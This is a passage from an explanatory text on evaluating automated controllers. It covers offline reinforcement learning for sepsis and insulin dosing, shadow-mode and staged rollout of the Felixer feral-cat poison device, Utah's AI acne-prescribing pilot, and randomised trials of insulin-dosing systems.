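One objection that has grown stronger since 2019 concerns averaging patient data over four hours. Jeter and colleagues warned that in that time a patient's blood pressure can collapse, a doctor can start a vasopressor, and the pressure can recover. The four-hour average then looks normal, so the policy may learn to give vasopressors to patients with normal pressure. The developers agreed that four hours was "quite coarse" and called it a compromise with the available data.

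Most later researchers kept fixed steps anyway. In *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) reviewed 50 healthcare studies of offline reinforcement learning and found that 43 had resampled their records into regular intervals. Researchers evaluated their policy only on past records in 45 of the studies and tested it in a prospective human trial in just three.

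Fixed time steps make it easy to give a policy information from the future. If a researcher pairs the average measurements from a four-hour window with the treatment from the same window, the averages include measurements taken after the treatment began, which the controller would not have when choosing a treatment at the bedside. Frost and colleagues cite recent research that found a significant risk of bias from this pairing.

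The usual remedy is to pair each treatment with measurements from the window before it. Frost and colleagues showed that this creates a different error. Suppose a nurse measures high glucose at 1:10 and raises the insulin at 1:24. One-hour windows pair the increase with glucose readings from before 1:00 and put the 1:10 reading in the next state, as if the insulin had caused it.

Frost and colleagues examined the records of 12,238 intensive-care patients on insulin infusions and found 39,342 cases in which staff raised the insulin after a high reading, with a median delay of 14 minutes. Two events 14 minutes apart fall within the same clock hour about 77% of the time, and within the same four-hour window about 94% of the time. Binning the actual records by time reversed the apparent order of more than 70% of these pairs.

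To find out how this affects a controller, the team had to compare its predicted performance with its real performance. Hospital records don't allow that, so the team used 30 virtual patients from the type 1 diabetes simulator. They modified the simulator so that the time between dosing decisions varied at random from 10 minutes to two hours. A partly trained policy stood in for a competent but imperfect clinician and generated millions of recorded steps. The team then trained three kinds of offline policy on the original records and on versions resampled to 10-minute, two-hour and four-hour steps, and ran the resulting policies in the simulator.

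All the policies trained on records binned into four-hour steps did worse than the simulated clinician they had learned from, and some scored up to 60% lower than policies trained on the original records. Yet fitted Q-evaluation on the binned records predicted scores 1.5 to 3 times as good as the clinician's for policies that actually matched the clinician or did worse. Its predictions for the two reinforcement learning methods were reasonably accurate on the original records, so binning had made the evaluation less reliable as well as the policies worse.

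The size of the effect may differ in hospitals, because the simulation timed decisions randomly, whereas real doctors act sooner when a patient deteriorates. *The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning* (2026), an earlier version of the work, notes that the team had not tested importance sampling, which many sepsis studies use. The good result on the original records is also a best case, because the simulated clinician had no bedside impressions that were missing from the records.

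Shorter steps help with timing but make importance sampling harder, because the policy's choices have more chances to differ from the doctors'. When Sun and Tang compared policies on real sepsis records, effective sample sizes went above 350 with eight-hour steps but reached only about 80 with one-hour steps. Policies trained on one-hour or two-hour steps still gave the best and most stable results overall, as long as the training used a fixed estimate of the doctors' behaviour. Frost and colleagues recommend keeping the original decision times and using a form of reinforcement learning that accounts for the varying gaps between them.

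### When to start vasopressin

Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, studied a narrower treatment decision than the AI Clinician's. Doctors usually treat septic shock, a severe form of sepsis with dangerously low blood pressure, with the vasopressor norepinephrine. They sometimes add a second vasopressor, vasopressin, but there is little trial evidence on when to start it. The team used the records of 3,608 patients from five California hospitals to train a policy that decided each hour whether to start vasopressin, then evaluated it on the records of 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals.

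The policy would have started vasopressin in 87% of these patients, whereas doctors did in 31%. It would also have started the drug earlier, while patients were on lower doses of norepinephrine. The odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when the doctors' action matched the policy's, after adjustment for recorded differences between patients. The table shows this result beside some of the team's checks. An odds ratio below 1 favours the policy, except in the check on odd and even hours, where the direction has no meaning.

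| Analysis | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | 0.81 | 0.73 to 0.91 |
| Policy trained with more weight on early rewards | 0.91 | 0.79 to 1.11 |
| Pennsylvania hospitals, adjusted for hospital and unit | 0.87 | 0.75 to 1.01 |
| Meaningless outcome: death in an odd or even hour | 1.17 | 0.94 to 1.44 |
| Arbitrary rule: always start after two hours | 1.10 | 0.94 to 1.30 |

The last two rows are falsification tests, in which a sound analysis should find no effect, and neither result was statistically significant. The arbitrary rule is the more informative test because it suggests that the analysis doesn't make every rule for starting vasopressin early look good. Three simple rules based on blood tests, drug doses or blood pressure also did worse than the doctors. The odd-hour test would miss an important kind of bias, since better general care would prevent deaths in both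 odd and even hours.

Confounding by sickness should make early vasopressin look harmful, as in the example of the useless drug, so it does not obviously explain the benefit. Kalimouttou and colleagues suggest instead that doctors who start vasopressin early may also watch their patients more closely. They calculated an E-value of 1.46, which means that to explain the whole result, a hidden factor would have to change both the chance of matching the policy and the chance of dying by a ratio of about 1.46. A hidden factor could easily be that strong in intensive care, and the records did not include the source of the infection or how soon doctors controlled it.

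The result also lost statistical significance when the team used two-hour steps instead of one-hour steps, or gave equal weight to every part of the reward. It is hard to tell from the records which choices are right, so the finding is a good reason to run a randomised trial of earlier vasopressin, but not to adopt the policy without one. Kalimouttou and colleagues also call for such trials.

### Moving a policy to another hospital

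Gottesman and colleagues warn that a learned policy may fail at a different hospital, or at the same hospital a year later if standards of treatment change. The vasopressin study tested the first risk unusually widely. Doctors at its California hospitals typically added vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of 0.14 micrograms per kilogram per minute, while those in Pennsylvania typically waited until 0.6. A policy that had only learned Californian habits would probably not have looked good in both places.

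Success in many hospitals does much less to rule out confounding. If doctors everywhere give more treatment to patients who look worse than their records suggest, every hospital's data will contain the same bias, and the results will agree because of it. The choice of hospitals can also make a policy look better than it is. Komorowski and colleagues excluded 331 of the 459 intensive care units in their second database, mostly because the records of doses were too sparse. This was sensible for the analysis, but it left the policy untested in the units where it would have had the poorest information.

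### Making the estimates more trustworthy

The easiest safeguard is to report the effective sample size beside every score and set a minimum before choosing a policy. Sun and Tang did this, with minimums from 40 to 300 depending on the step length and training method. They chose these by hand, and no standard exists. A policy can also pass the minimum without clearly outscoring the doctors. One of their hourly policies had an effective sample size of 48 and scored 95.82, but its 95% interval of 93.47 to 97.90 included the doctors' score of 94.09.

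An evaluator can then examine the heavily weighted patients. If they are younger or less sick than the rest, the score describes the policy's performance on easy cases. Clinicians should read some of these patients' records in full, along with others in which the policy differs most from what the doctors did. They may recognise a recommendation as dangerous, or see a reason for the doctor's choice that is missing from the data.

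Scoring policies whose true quality is roughly known can also expose weaknesses in the evaluation method, as the no-drug policy did when it received an implausibly high score. Frost and colleagues' simulation allows a stricter check. A developer can use it to generate artificial records with the same gaps and time steps as the hospital's, run the whole evaluation on them, and compare the predicted results with the policy's actual results in the simulator. If the evaluation fails this check, there is little reason to trust it on real patients, and even if it passes, it may still fail on them because of confounding.

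Gottesman and colleagues conclude that past records are most reliable for refining existing practice, because more records match a policy close to the doctors' own. If a policy departs from usual care at only one of the 18 steps, and half the doctors made the same choice there, half the records remain usable. If it departs at all 18 steps and half the remaining records match at each one, only one in 262,144 is usable.

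## Running without acting, then acting within limits

In shadow mode, a developer runs the controller on live data and records its choices without carrying them out, instead of searching old records for cases that match a new policy. If the choices look sound, the developer can begin a staged rollout, letting the controller act on a small scale or under tight limits and extending its authority as results come in. An Australian device for killing feral cats is an unusually complete example of both, because researchers have published results from every stage.

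### From pens to photographs

The Felixer is a solar-powered box that stands beside a track or fence. If it classes a passing animal as a cat, it squirts gel containing the poison 1080 onto the animal's fur, and the cat swallows the poison while grooming. Older models use lidar, which measures distance with laser beams. Rickards, Read and colleagues (2022) explain in *Is the Felixer cat control device safe for marsupial carnivores?* that, to be classed as a cat, a target must break two side beams at about the same distance and at a cat's usual speed. It must not touch a higher beam, or block a lower one for longer than a walking cat's legs would. Newer models add a camera and image-recognition software. All models photograph whatever breaks a beam, so staff can check every decision afterwards.

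The device only has to decide whether to fire, but a wrong decision can poison a threatened animal. It also works in a closed loop, because killing a cat changes which animals pass it later.

Researchers began in pens, where six of seven cats died after a Felixer fired at them (Pedler, Read and colleagues, 2024, *Operational field trialling of Felixer™ grooming traps*). Pens are also a quick way to test the device on rare animals. Wayne, Chambers and colleagues (2023, *Felixer™ grooming trap trial, 2020–23*) recorded 793 passes by numbats, a small endangered marsupial, in a week at Perth Zoo. All their later work added only 75. The device never classified a numbat as a cat, but the zoo passes came from a few captive animals walking past repeatedly, so they are weaker evidence about wild numbats than they may seem.

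The next stage is photo-only mode, in which the device runs in the field without poison. Rickards and colleagues used this mode at nine field sites and two wildlife parks in Tasmania, and at one site in New South Wales. They were particularly concerned about native carnivores that resemble cats in size and shape. The device would have fired at spotted-tailed quolls in one of 507 passes and at eastern quolls in none of 154. But it would have fired at Tasmanian devils, which are endangered, in 23% of 528 passes. It identified cats in only 48% of passes.

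A cartridge holds 8 milligrams of 1080, and the dose that kills half of all devils is 4.2 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. One cartridge could therefore deliver that dose to any devil under about 1.9 kilograms, so young devils are at particular risk. Photo-only mode revealed this problem without poisoning any devils.

### The 0.5% limit

Australian guidance now requires users of a feral cat control device to run it in photo-only mode for at least two weeks before loading poison. According to *Feral cat management tool*, users must not switch to poison mode if the device has misidentified more than 0.5% of off-target animals. Some states and territories require a longer photo-only period.

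Two weeks may be too short to test that limit. By the rule of three, it takes about 600 independent passes without an error to rule out a misidentification rate above 0.5% with 95% confidence. At Central Perup, one of the forest sites that Wayne and colleagues studied, each device recorded about 3.7 off-target passes a night, so one device would collect about 50 in two weeks. Even if all 50 were error-free, the true error rate could be nearly 6%. Eight devices would collect about 410 passes, which is still too few. By the same rule, the 154 error-free passes by eastern quolls rule out only rates above about 2%.

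An overall percentage can also hide a danger to one species. Suppose a Tasmanian site records 1,000 off-target passes and devils account for 15 of them. At the rate that Rickards and colleagues found, the device would misidentify three or four devils. If it made no other mistakes, the site would pass the 0.5% test even though the device had sprayed nearly a quarter of the devils. A separate limit for each vulnerable species would prevent this but would require much more data on rare animals.

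The regulator's conditions exempt some species that tolerate the poison well. In the jarrah forests of Western Australia, Wayne and colleagues tested the device in a standard mode and in a conservative mode with stricter criteria for firing. When the device only took photos, standard mode misidentified 1.0% of off-target passes, twice the limit. Most of the misidentified animals were woylies, small marsupials that would need about 19 cartridges to reach a median lethal dose. Excluding the exempt species, the rate was 0.19%.

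The error rate also varied between sites. At Yackelup, where the team had placed devices so that as many tammar wallabies as possible would pass them, standard mode misidentified two tammars in 133 off-target passes, or 1.5%. The team used poison there only in conservative mode. At Central Perup, the rate excluding exempt species was 0.10%, and the team later used poison in standard mode. A separate photo-only test at each site is sensible because the error rate depends on which animals live there.

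### What changed when the device was armed

The first field trial of armed Felixers for controlling cats took place in early 2018 in a fenced reserve in South Australia. Moseby, McGregor and Read describe it in *Effectiveness of the Felixer grooming trap for the control of feral cats*. They put 20 devices in a 26-square-kilometre paddock for six weeks and used a neighbouring paddock without devices for comparison. Their criteria for success were that the devices fire on more than 60% of cat passes and fewer than 5% of off-target passes.

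The Felixer devices fired on 33 of 43 passes by cats (77%) and on none of 1,024 other passes. The estimated number of cats fell from 48 to 17, while cat activity in the comparison paddock did not change. After the trial, a shooter killed the remaining 19 cats, none of which matched the photographs of cats the devices had fired at. This is good evidence that the Felixer can kill most of the cats in a closed area, although it comes from one treated paddock.

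The clean safety record is weaker evidence than it looks. Of the 1,024 passes, 201 were by vehicles, and two devices recorded most of the 358 bird passes because the same birds kept standing in front of them. Only one pass was by a bilby, a threatened marsupial, and in a later trial elsewhere a Felixer fired at a bilby.

In the unfenced jarrah forest trial, Wayne and colleagues armed up to eight devices in each of four areas of about 14,000 hectares. The table shows how often the devices identified animals as targets before and after the team loaded the poison.

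| Setting | Cat passes identified | Off-target passes identified |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative, photo-only | 13 of 25 (52%) | 1 of 2,186 |
| Conservative, poison | 25 of 80 (31%) | 0 of 2,110 |
| Standard, photo-only | 11 of 16 (69%) | 21 of 2,088 |
| Standard, poison | 5 of 12 (42%) | 7 of 1,645 |

The software used the same criteria whether or not the device was armed, so the drop for cats needs another explanation. Wayne and colleagues suggest that in photo-only mode the device kept photographing the same relaxed cats, which walked past side-on and were easy to identify. In poison mode, a cat like this would be killed or frightened off the first time the device fired.

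For example, suppose the device identifies five bold cats on 80% of their passes and five wary cats on 20%. If each cat passes five times in photo-only mode, the device identifies 50% of all passes. In poison mode, suppose each cat still makes up to five passes but never returns once the device has identified it and fired. A bold cat then makes about 1.25 passes on average and a wary one about 3.4, so most passes are by wary cats. The overall identification rate falls to 36%, although the device and each cat's behaviour are unchanged.

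The forest numbers are small enough that chance could explain part of the drop, but the rate fell at both sites where the team ran the same setting with and without poison. A developer who planned the number of devices from the photo-only figures would probably have ordered too few.

Shadow mode cannot show the effects of a controller's actions, and in the forest those actions also affected cats that never met a device. In the third trial, the Felixers targeted 17 cats, the most in any of the four trials. After the team removed the devices, cat activity rose quickly and passed the level at the comparison site in about six weeks, probably because other cats moved into the empty territory. The South Australian paddock could not have shown this effect because its fence kept new cats out.

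A comparison site is therefore essential even after a good shadow test. *Deploying AI in the war against feral cats*, by South West NRM, a partner in the forest trial, cites a drop in cat activity of up to 49%. That figure comes from the third trial, when activity at the comparison site also fell, by 44%. The difference between the sites was statistically significant only in the first trial, when activity fell by 23% at the treated site and rose by 43% at the comparison site.

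Even photo-only running can change the behaviour it measures. At the first forest site, the team placed extra cameras within five metres of the devices, and many cats moved too slowly for the devices to class them as targets. Wayne and colleagues think the cats had noticed the cameras. Such slow movement was much less common after the team moved the cameras further away.

### Thirty months in the desert

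A long deployment revealed problems that short trials had mostly missed. Pedler and colleagues ran up to nine armed Felixers in the Strzelecki Desert from March 2021 to August 2023. The state parks service allowed only conservative mode for the first 24 months, then permitted standard mode for the last six.

The devices recorded 17,425 passes by animals and objects, including 1,144 by cats, and fired at 292 of the cats. They also fired at nine kangaroos, one bilby, one fox (a permitted target) and a tumbleweed in a dust storm. Conservative lidar models fired on 20% to 23% of cat passes. Standard mode raised this to 40–43%, but also raised the share of kangaroo passes that led to a firing from 0.4% to 2.3%.

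Models with image recognition fired on 44% of cat passes, barely more than standard lidar models, and never fired at an off-target animal. But they had been available for only 601 nights. The lidar models had 11 off-target firings in 4,723 nights, equivalent to 1.4 in 601 nights. At that rate, there would be about a 25% chance of seeing none in 601 nights, so the result is encouraging but doesn't yet show that the newer models are safer.

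The bilby incident shows how much the surroundings can matter, because staff had altered the ground in front of the device by dragging the track to look for cat footprints. *The bush turkey among the cats* (Reardon-Smith, 2025) describes a ranger in a Queensland rainforest scraping the soil with a shovel until it is level enough for the lasers. A test of the device is therefore partly a test of how people prepare the site, so a different crew may get different results.

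Felixers fired at satellite-collared cats nine times, and six of the cats died. Mechanical and software faults explained two of the three failures, and the third remained unexplained. Of the 190 cats fired at in the main treated area, at least 24 survived, 18 of them because staff had loaded too few capsules, so the mechanism made a loud noise but released no gel. After one such misfire, researchers tracked a collared male for nine months. He stayed in an area with several Felixers, but none photographed him again. He had probably learned to avoid them, which can't happen while a controller only takes photographs.

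Faults were also common. The three models were out of action for 15% to 18% of nights on average, and every unit went back to the manufacturer at least once. The manufacturer issued 11 software upgrades during the trial. These fixed many problems, but they also changed the controller slightly each time, so the 30-month record covers a series of different versions, and the last was tested for much less than 30 months.

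Over the final 12 months, cat activity in the treated area averaged less than half that in a neighbouring area without cat control. Pedler and colleagues warn that they had only one area of each kind, that the areas may have differed in other ways, and that cats could move between them. Felixers cost about as much per cat as professional shooters. They cost 274 Australian dollars per cat in July 2023 and 597 in August, while two shooting campaigns later that year cost 299 and 571. The Felixer figures count every cat that a device fired at, so the cost per cat killed was somewhat higher.

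When Western Australia's feral cat working group (WAFCWG) described the programme, researchers and land managers had deployed more than 180 Felixer units across Australia, each starting in photo-only mode. AuManufacturing's *Thylation's Felixer trap outsmarts feral cats with AI* reports that the system targeted no native species in a six-month trial in a Queensland rainforest. Nobody can calculate an upper bound on the error rate from that result without knowing how many native animals passed.

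### From silent advice to visible advice

The AI Clinician's developers also began with shadow mode when they moved their sepsis policy from old records to the bedside. They later showed its recommendations to intensive-care doctors, who still made the decisions.

In a hospital, shadow mode can show whether the software handles missing or late measurements and whether its doses look reasonable to doctors. But the patient always receives the doctor's dose. If the AI would have given less fluid at 10:00, its recommendation at 14:00 is still based on a patient who received the larger amount. Even a long run in shadow mode therefore tests the AI's decisions only one at a time, without showing how it would handle the effects of its own earlier doses over a complete course of treatment.

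Once doctors see an AI's advice, it can affect treatment through them, so their reactions need testing too. Members of the AI Clinician team studied this away from patients in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023). They asked 86 intensive-care doctors to choose doses of two drugs for 16 computer-based cases each. Seeing an AI's suggestion strongly influenced the doses the doctors chose. Adding a simple explanation did not increase that influence, and doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were did not match the explanations' effect on prescriptions.

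A smaller experiment by the same group, *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI recommendations* (2024), put 19 doctors in a simulation suite. The doctors looked longer at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but paid no more attention to the explanations when the advice was unsafe. Doctors may therefore notice bad advice, but the explanations did not seem to help them. Neither study could show whether patients would do better. They do show that agreement between doctor and AI is weaker evidence once the doctor has seen the recommendation, because the doctor is then not an independent check on it.

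### What a hundred clean prescriptions would show

Utah is using a staged rollout for an AI that prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (*Becker's Hospital Review*, October 2026) reports that the system, made by Nolla Health, can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards. Beyond that, a physician checks only a weekly sample.

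Suppose the physician finds nothing wrong in the first 100 cases. By the rule of three, this rules out an error rate above about 3%.

The next stage exposes patients to any remaining errors. At an error rate of 3%, 12 of the next 400 patients would receive wrong prescriptions, and some might use the treatment before the physician reviewed it. That risk may be acceptable for a cream that irritates the skin, but not for insulin. If all 500 cases were free of errors, the upper bound on the error rate would fall to 0.6%.

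These figures assume that the physician catches every error. Some mistakes show up only after weeks of treatment, and a physician who sees the AI's choice first may accept it too readily. Rare patient groups raise the same problem as the single bilby in South Australia. Some acne treatments are unsuitable during pregnancy, for example, and if only three of the first 100 patients were pregnant, a clean record would be very weak evidence that the AI treats pregnant patients correctly.

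The weekly sample is mainly useful for detecting later changes, and larger samples detect them more reliably. If a physician checked 20 prescriptions a week and 1% were wrong, about four weeks in five would show no errors. The physician would need about 15 weeks to have a 95% chance of finding one.

### Limiting what a controller can do

Limiting a controller's authority can reduce the testing it needs. In Utah, the AI can prescribe only from a short list that excludes tablets, so nobody has to show that it prescribes them safely. Testers can concentrate on whether it recognises acne, chooses suitably from the list and refers other patients to a doctor.

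The Felixer is limited mainly by the dose in each cartridge. It must also wait two minutes after firing, and the regulator normally allows only ten cartridges at a time. A woylie would need about 19 cartridges to reach a median lethal dose, so the safety case for woylies does not depend on perfect identification. A chuditch, Western Australia's quoll, would need only two, so Wayne and colleagues also had to show that the device rarely mistakes chuditch for cats. It made no such mistake in 503 passes. One cartridge can far exceed a lethal dose for a small dog, so owners can fit their pets with Bluetooth tags that deactivate the device.

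A dose limit that is safe in one region may not be safe in another. An adult western grey kangaroo would need about 238 cartridges to reach a median lethal dose, by the figures Wayne and colleagues use. Rickards and colleagues give a much lower tolerance for eastern grey kangaroos, 0.29 milligrams per kilogram, so one cartridge could deliver that dose to an animal weighing up to 27 kilograms. An exemption based on western kangaroos would be dangerous if managers applied it to eastern ones.

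A controller that acts repeatedly needs a limit on the total dose as well as on each dose. Suppose an insulin pump may add at most 0.05 units to the background dose every five minutes, and one unit lowers a particular patient's glucose by 50 milligrams per decilitre. If the sensor reads too high for an hour, the pump can add up to 0.6 units, which would eventually lower glucose from 110 to 80. A second hour could take it to 50, which is dangerously low. A further limit of 0.6 extra units in any two hours would let testers check the worst case over that period for any policy, without having to predict every dose a neural network might choose.

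A more cautious controller does less good. In the desert, conservative mode roughly halved the share of cat passes that led to a firing. A developer who tightens limits therefore has to check both that the controller is safe and that it still achieves its purpose.

Many controllers also need a simple rule to fall back on when a sensor fails or readings look wrong. The Felixer can hold fire, since the worst result is usually a missed cat. A sepsis patient still needs treatment when the AI stops, so the fallback has to be a doctor who is available and knows what doses the patient has already received. Testers also need to check that handover by interrupting the controller at awkward moments during a simulated course of treatment.

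## Randomised trials in patients

A staged rollout can reveal a controller's mistakes, but it doesn't show whether patients do better than they would have without the controller. People admitted to hospital with high blood sugar usually improve under ordinary care, so improvement under an AI system may have nothing to do with the AI. A randomised trial addresses this problem by using chance to decide who gets the new treatment. In the earlier example, doctors gave a useless drug mostly to sicker patients, and the drug appeared in the records to double the death rate. If a coin toss had decided who got the drug, about 50 of the 100 sicker patients would have ended up in each group, and about 25% of each group would have died.

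### Phases of testing

Drug developers test a new drug in phases. A phase 1 trial usually gives it to a few dozen people to check for side effects and find a tolerable dose. Phase 2 tests for early signs that the drug works in patients, and phase 3 compares it with existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. *Pen-administered low-dose dasiglucagon vs usual care* describes a 24-person phase 2 trial of dasiglucagon, a drug that raises low blood glucose. A phase 3 trial of icodec, a once-weekly insulin injection, lasted a year and enrolled 1,085 people at 176 sites (MDedge).

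The difference in size matters most for harms. If none of 24 people has a particular serious reaction, the true rate could still be nearly 12%. If none of 500 people has it, the rate is probably below 0.6%.

People in the icodec trial who took the weekly insulin also used an app that told them how much to inject. Their HbA1c, a blood measure of average glucose over two to three months, fell from 8.96% to 7.24%. In the comparison group, which took daily insulin without the app, it fell from 8.88% to 7.61%. HbA1c fell more with the new treatment, but the trial can't show how much of the difference came from the app because it had no third group taking weekly insulin alone.

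Developers of devices and software mostly don't number their trial phases. WhichTrial's *Artificial Intelligence-assisted Insulin System in Type 2 Diabetes in General Wards*, for instance, lists the trial's phase as "N/A". Developers usually run a small feasibility study, then a pivotal trial that provides the main evidence for approval.

### Crossover trials

In a crossover trial, each participant uses both treatments, in random order. Suppose Anna's glucose is in the target range 80% of the time with her old pump, Ben's is in range 50% of the time with his, and a new controller adds 5 percentage points for either of them. If Anna keeps the old pump and Ben gets the new controller, the new controller looks 25 points worse, because Ben's 55% is compared with Anna's 80%. If Anna and Ben each use both, the trial compares each person's two results and finds the 5-point gain.

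*Day-and-night glycaemic control with closed-loop insulin delivery versus conventional insulin pump therapy* reports a trial in which 29 adults used both a closed-loop system and their usual pump. Their time in range was 76.2% with the closed-loop system and 65.6% with the pump, and the 95% interval for the gain was 7.6 to 13.4 percentage points. Judging by how much the participants differed from one another, a trial with two separate groups would have needed more than 100 people to get an interval that narrow.

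In a crossover trial, the first treatment can affect results in the second period. The dasiglucagon trial left three to seven days between its two-week periods so that the first treatment could wear off. That break may be too short if patients learn new habits from using a controller. The design also fails when the outcome is permanent, because a patient who dies of sepsis during the first treatment can't receive the second.

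### RL-DITR, from records to 16 patients

In type 2 diabetes, the body responds poorly to insulin, and many people eventually need insulin injections. Doctors adjust the dose in steps, a process called titration. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes RL-DITR, a system that learned to adjust doses for hospital patients. The team used the records of 12,981 patients from two Shanghai hospitals, covering almost 120,000 days of treatment, and divided each day into seven periods around meals and bedtime.

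The team first trained a neural network, the patient model, to predict a patient's next glucose reading from the patient's history and insulin dose. It served as a simulator, but one learned from records instead of built from physiology. A second network, the policy, then practised on it. Each glucose reading earned a reward between −1 and 1, and any reading below 70 mg/dL earned −1. Training made the sum of three terms as small as possible:

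L(records) + L(simulated) + L(doctors)

The first term favours doses that led to good glucose levels in the hospital records. The second favours doses that led to good levels when the policy tried them on the patient model. The third penalises departures from the dose the doctor chose. This keeps the policy near doses that the records cover well, but limits how far it can improve on the doctors.

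The patient model's forecasts were off by about 38 mg/dL on average in the internal test and 41 in the external one, both under doses that doctors had chosen. Ibrahim and colleagues, studying other networks, found that such forecasts can look accurate even when the network gets the effect of insulin backwards. Much of the evidence therefore had to come from the tests with doctors and patients, and the table shows the main ones.

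| Stage | Patients | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old records | 40 | Distance from the doses that three specialists agreed on | 1.18 units for the AI, 1.46 for junior doctors, 0.95 for senior ones |
| Records from another hospital | 45 | Blind choice between the AI's plan and the treating doctor's, for 40 cases | Specialists preferred the AI's plan 64% of the time, and 66% when asked again |
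| Bedside review | 20 | Whether doctors would use the AI's plan | Doctors adopted 77.5% of plans at the second review |
| Feasibility trial | 16 | Glucose on the first and last days of treatment | Average fell from 200 to 155 mg/dL |

In the first two stages, the specialists judged plans on paper and no patient received the AI's doses. A high score therefore means that the AI dosed as the specialists would have, or in a way they liked. At the bedside, adoption rose after the doctors had worked with the system for a while. They may have learned that it was reliable or just got used to it.

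The 2022 feasibility trial of RL-DITR lasted up to five days per patient. Doctors adopted 90.2% of the recommendations, time in range rose from 61.4% on the first day to 85.5% on the last, and time below 70 mg/dL hardly changed. But the trial had no comparison group. To calculate how many patients it needed, the team assumed that doctors adjusting insulin themselves would lower average glucose by about 45 mg/dL. Average glucose also fell by 45 mg/dL under RL-DITR. The trial showed that the system could run on a ward without obvious harm, but gave no reason to think that it did better than the doctors would have. Wang and colleagues call for a large randomised trial to test whether it does.

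### The 2025 randomised trial

The randomised trial that the same Shanghai department published in 2025 tested iNCDSS, a different system from RL-DITR. According to the trial's *Study protocol*, iNCDSS imitates the doses that senior doctors chose between 2013 and 2018. It uses XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, rather than reinforcement learning. In *Real-time artificial intelligence assisted insulin dosage titration system for glucose control*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) had already tried it on 23 patients for a week, again without a comparison group. Doctors accepted 97.8% of its doses.

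Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, randomly assigned 149 patients at three hospitals to have their insulin dosed by the iNCDSS software or by senior doctors with more than ten years' experience. The patients did not know which group they were in. They all wore a glucose sensor for five days but could not see its readings, and both the doctors and the software worked from finger-prick tests instead. The main outcome was therefore measured with sensor data that had played no part in the dosing.

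This was a noninferiority trial, which tests whether a new treatment is at most slightly worse than the old one. The researchers decided beforehand to accept a shortfall of up to 6 percentage points of time in range, or about 86 minutes a day. The AI group spent 76.4% of the time in range and the doctors' group 73.6%. After adjustment, the difference was 2.7 points in the AI's favour, with a 95% interval from −2.7 to 8.0. The lower end is above −6, so the AI met the criterion for noninferiority. The interval also includes zero, so the trial did not show that the AI was better.

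If the AI group had instead finished one point behind, an interval of the same width would have run from about −6.4 to 4.4, and the AI would have failed. The trial's designers had planned for an 80% chance that a system exactly as good as the doctors would pass, but patients' results varied more than expected, which lowered the chance to about 60%.

Passing a comparison with senior doctors is roughly what one would expect from a system that copies them well. The result is most useful for hospitals without these specialists, but the trial took place on wards that had them. RL-DITR was also running at Zhongshan Hospital, the largest of these research sites, from November 2021, while the trial was recruiting. If doctors in the comparison group also saw its doses, the two groups were more alike than planned.

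### What 99% adoption means

Doctors reviewed the AI's doses on their morning rounds and adopted 752 of 760 recommendations. If they had rejected half, the trial would have been a poor test of the software, because doctors would have chosen half of the AI group's doses.

*Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a review of randomised trials, reports that users accepted 78.7% of the adaptive doses recommended by ABC4D, a mealtime insulin calculator, compared with 93.5% of the doses recommended by an ordinary calculator. It also reports that the trial found no benefit from ABC4D. The adaptive doses may have been no better than the ordinary ones, or users may have rejected some of the good ones.

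High adoption is weaker evidence that the AI's advice was right, because a program that imitates senior doctors will usually suggest something close to what the doctor was about to order. Doctors may also have followed its advice when they would otherwise have chosen differently, as intensive-care doctors often did in the AI Clinician team's experiments with sepsis cases.

The eight rejected recommendations could matter more than the 752 adopted ones. If even one of them was a serious overdose, the AI group's safety record depended on the doctor who stopped it. There were eight rejections among 75 patients. At the same rate, a hospital that treated 1,000 patients without the review would give about 107 doses that a doctor would have rejected. Eight cases are far too few to show how reliably doctors catch bad advice, but researchers could test that by including deliberately wrong doses in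 simulated cases.

As a further protection, two senior doctors from outside both groups would review the AI's plan if a patient's glucose rose above 360 mg/dL or fell below 54 mg/dL. If they disagreed with the plan, the patient would leave the trial and return to ordinary treatment. The safety results therefore apply only to the software with both checks in place.

### Automated pumps in type 1 diabetes

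An automated insulin pump adjusts its doses without waiting for a doctor's approval, so its trials test the controller more directly. The pivotal trial of Control-IQ, published in 2019, compared the system with a pump and glucose sensor without the automation. Because both groups had sensors, the comparison isolated the controller's effect fairly well. *New closed-loop insulin systems* reports that all 168 participants, aged 14 or over, completed the six-month trial. The share of time with glucose in the target range rose from 61% to 71% with Control-IQ, a gain of nearly two and a half hours a day, and stayed at 59% in the other group. The Control-IQ group also spent less time with low glucose.

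*Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy* combined seven later trials and also found a gain, averaging 11.75 points, although the reduction in daytime lows was not statistically significant. The gain persisted outside trials, in a year of records from more than 9,000 users (*One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology*).

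There is much less evidence for neural-network controllers. *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* (University of Virginia, 2024) describes a crossover trial of a network that copies an established controller that forecasts glucose with a mathematical model. Fifteen adults stayed in a hotel and used each controller for about 20 hours. Al-Dhaleai and colleagues report that glucose was in range 86.1% of the time with the network and 87.5% with the original, and below 70 mg/dL 1.9% and 1.8% of the time. The network needed a sixth of the computation, which would make it easier to run on a pump.

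The original controller's safety record is some evidence that a copy is safe, but only in conditions where both give the same doses. The network controlled dosing for about 12 patient-days in the whole trial, mostly in ordinary conditions. A network could match the original in all of those conditions and still give a very different dose during a fever or after a sensor fault. Developers can look for such differences much more easily than in a trial by feeding both controllers the same millions of simulated readings.

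A system that works without meal announcements must first detect that the person has eaten. In *Enabling fully automated insulin delivery through meal detection and size estimation*, Mosquera-Lopez, Wilson and colleagues (2023) tested a meal detector in patients. It detected 83% of meals but took 26 minutes on average, and about one in six of its detections was false. A late dose lets glucose climb, and a dose triggered by a false detection can push it too low.

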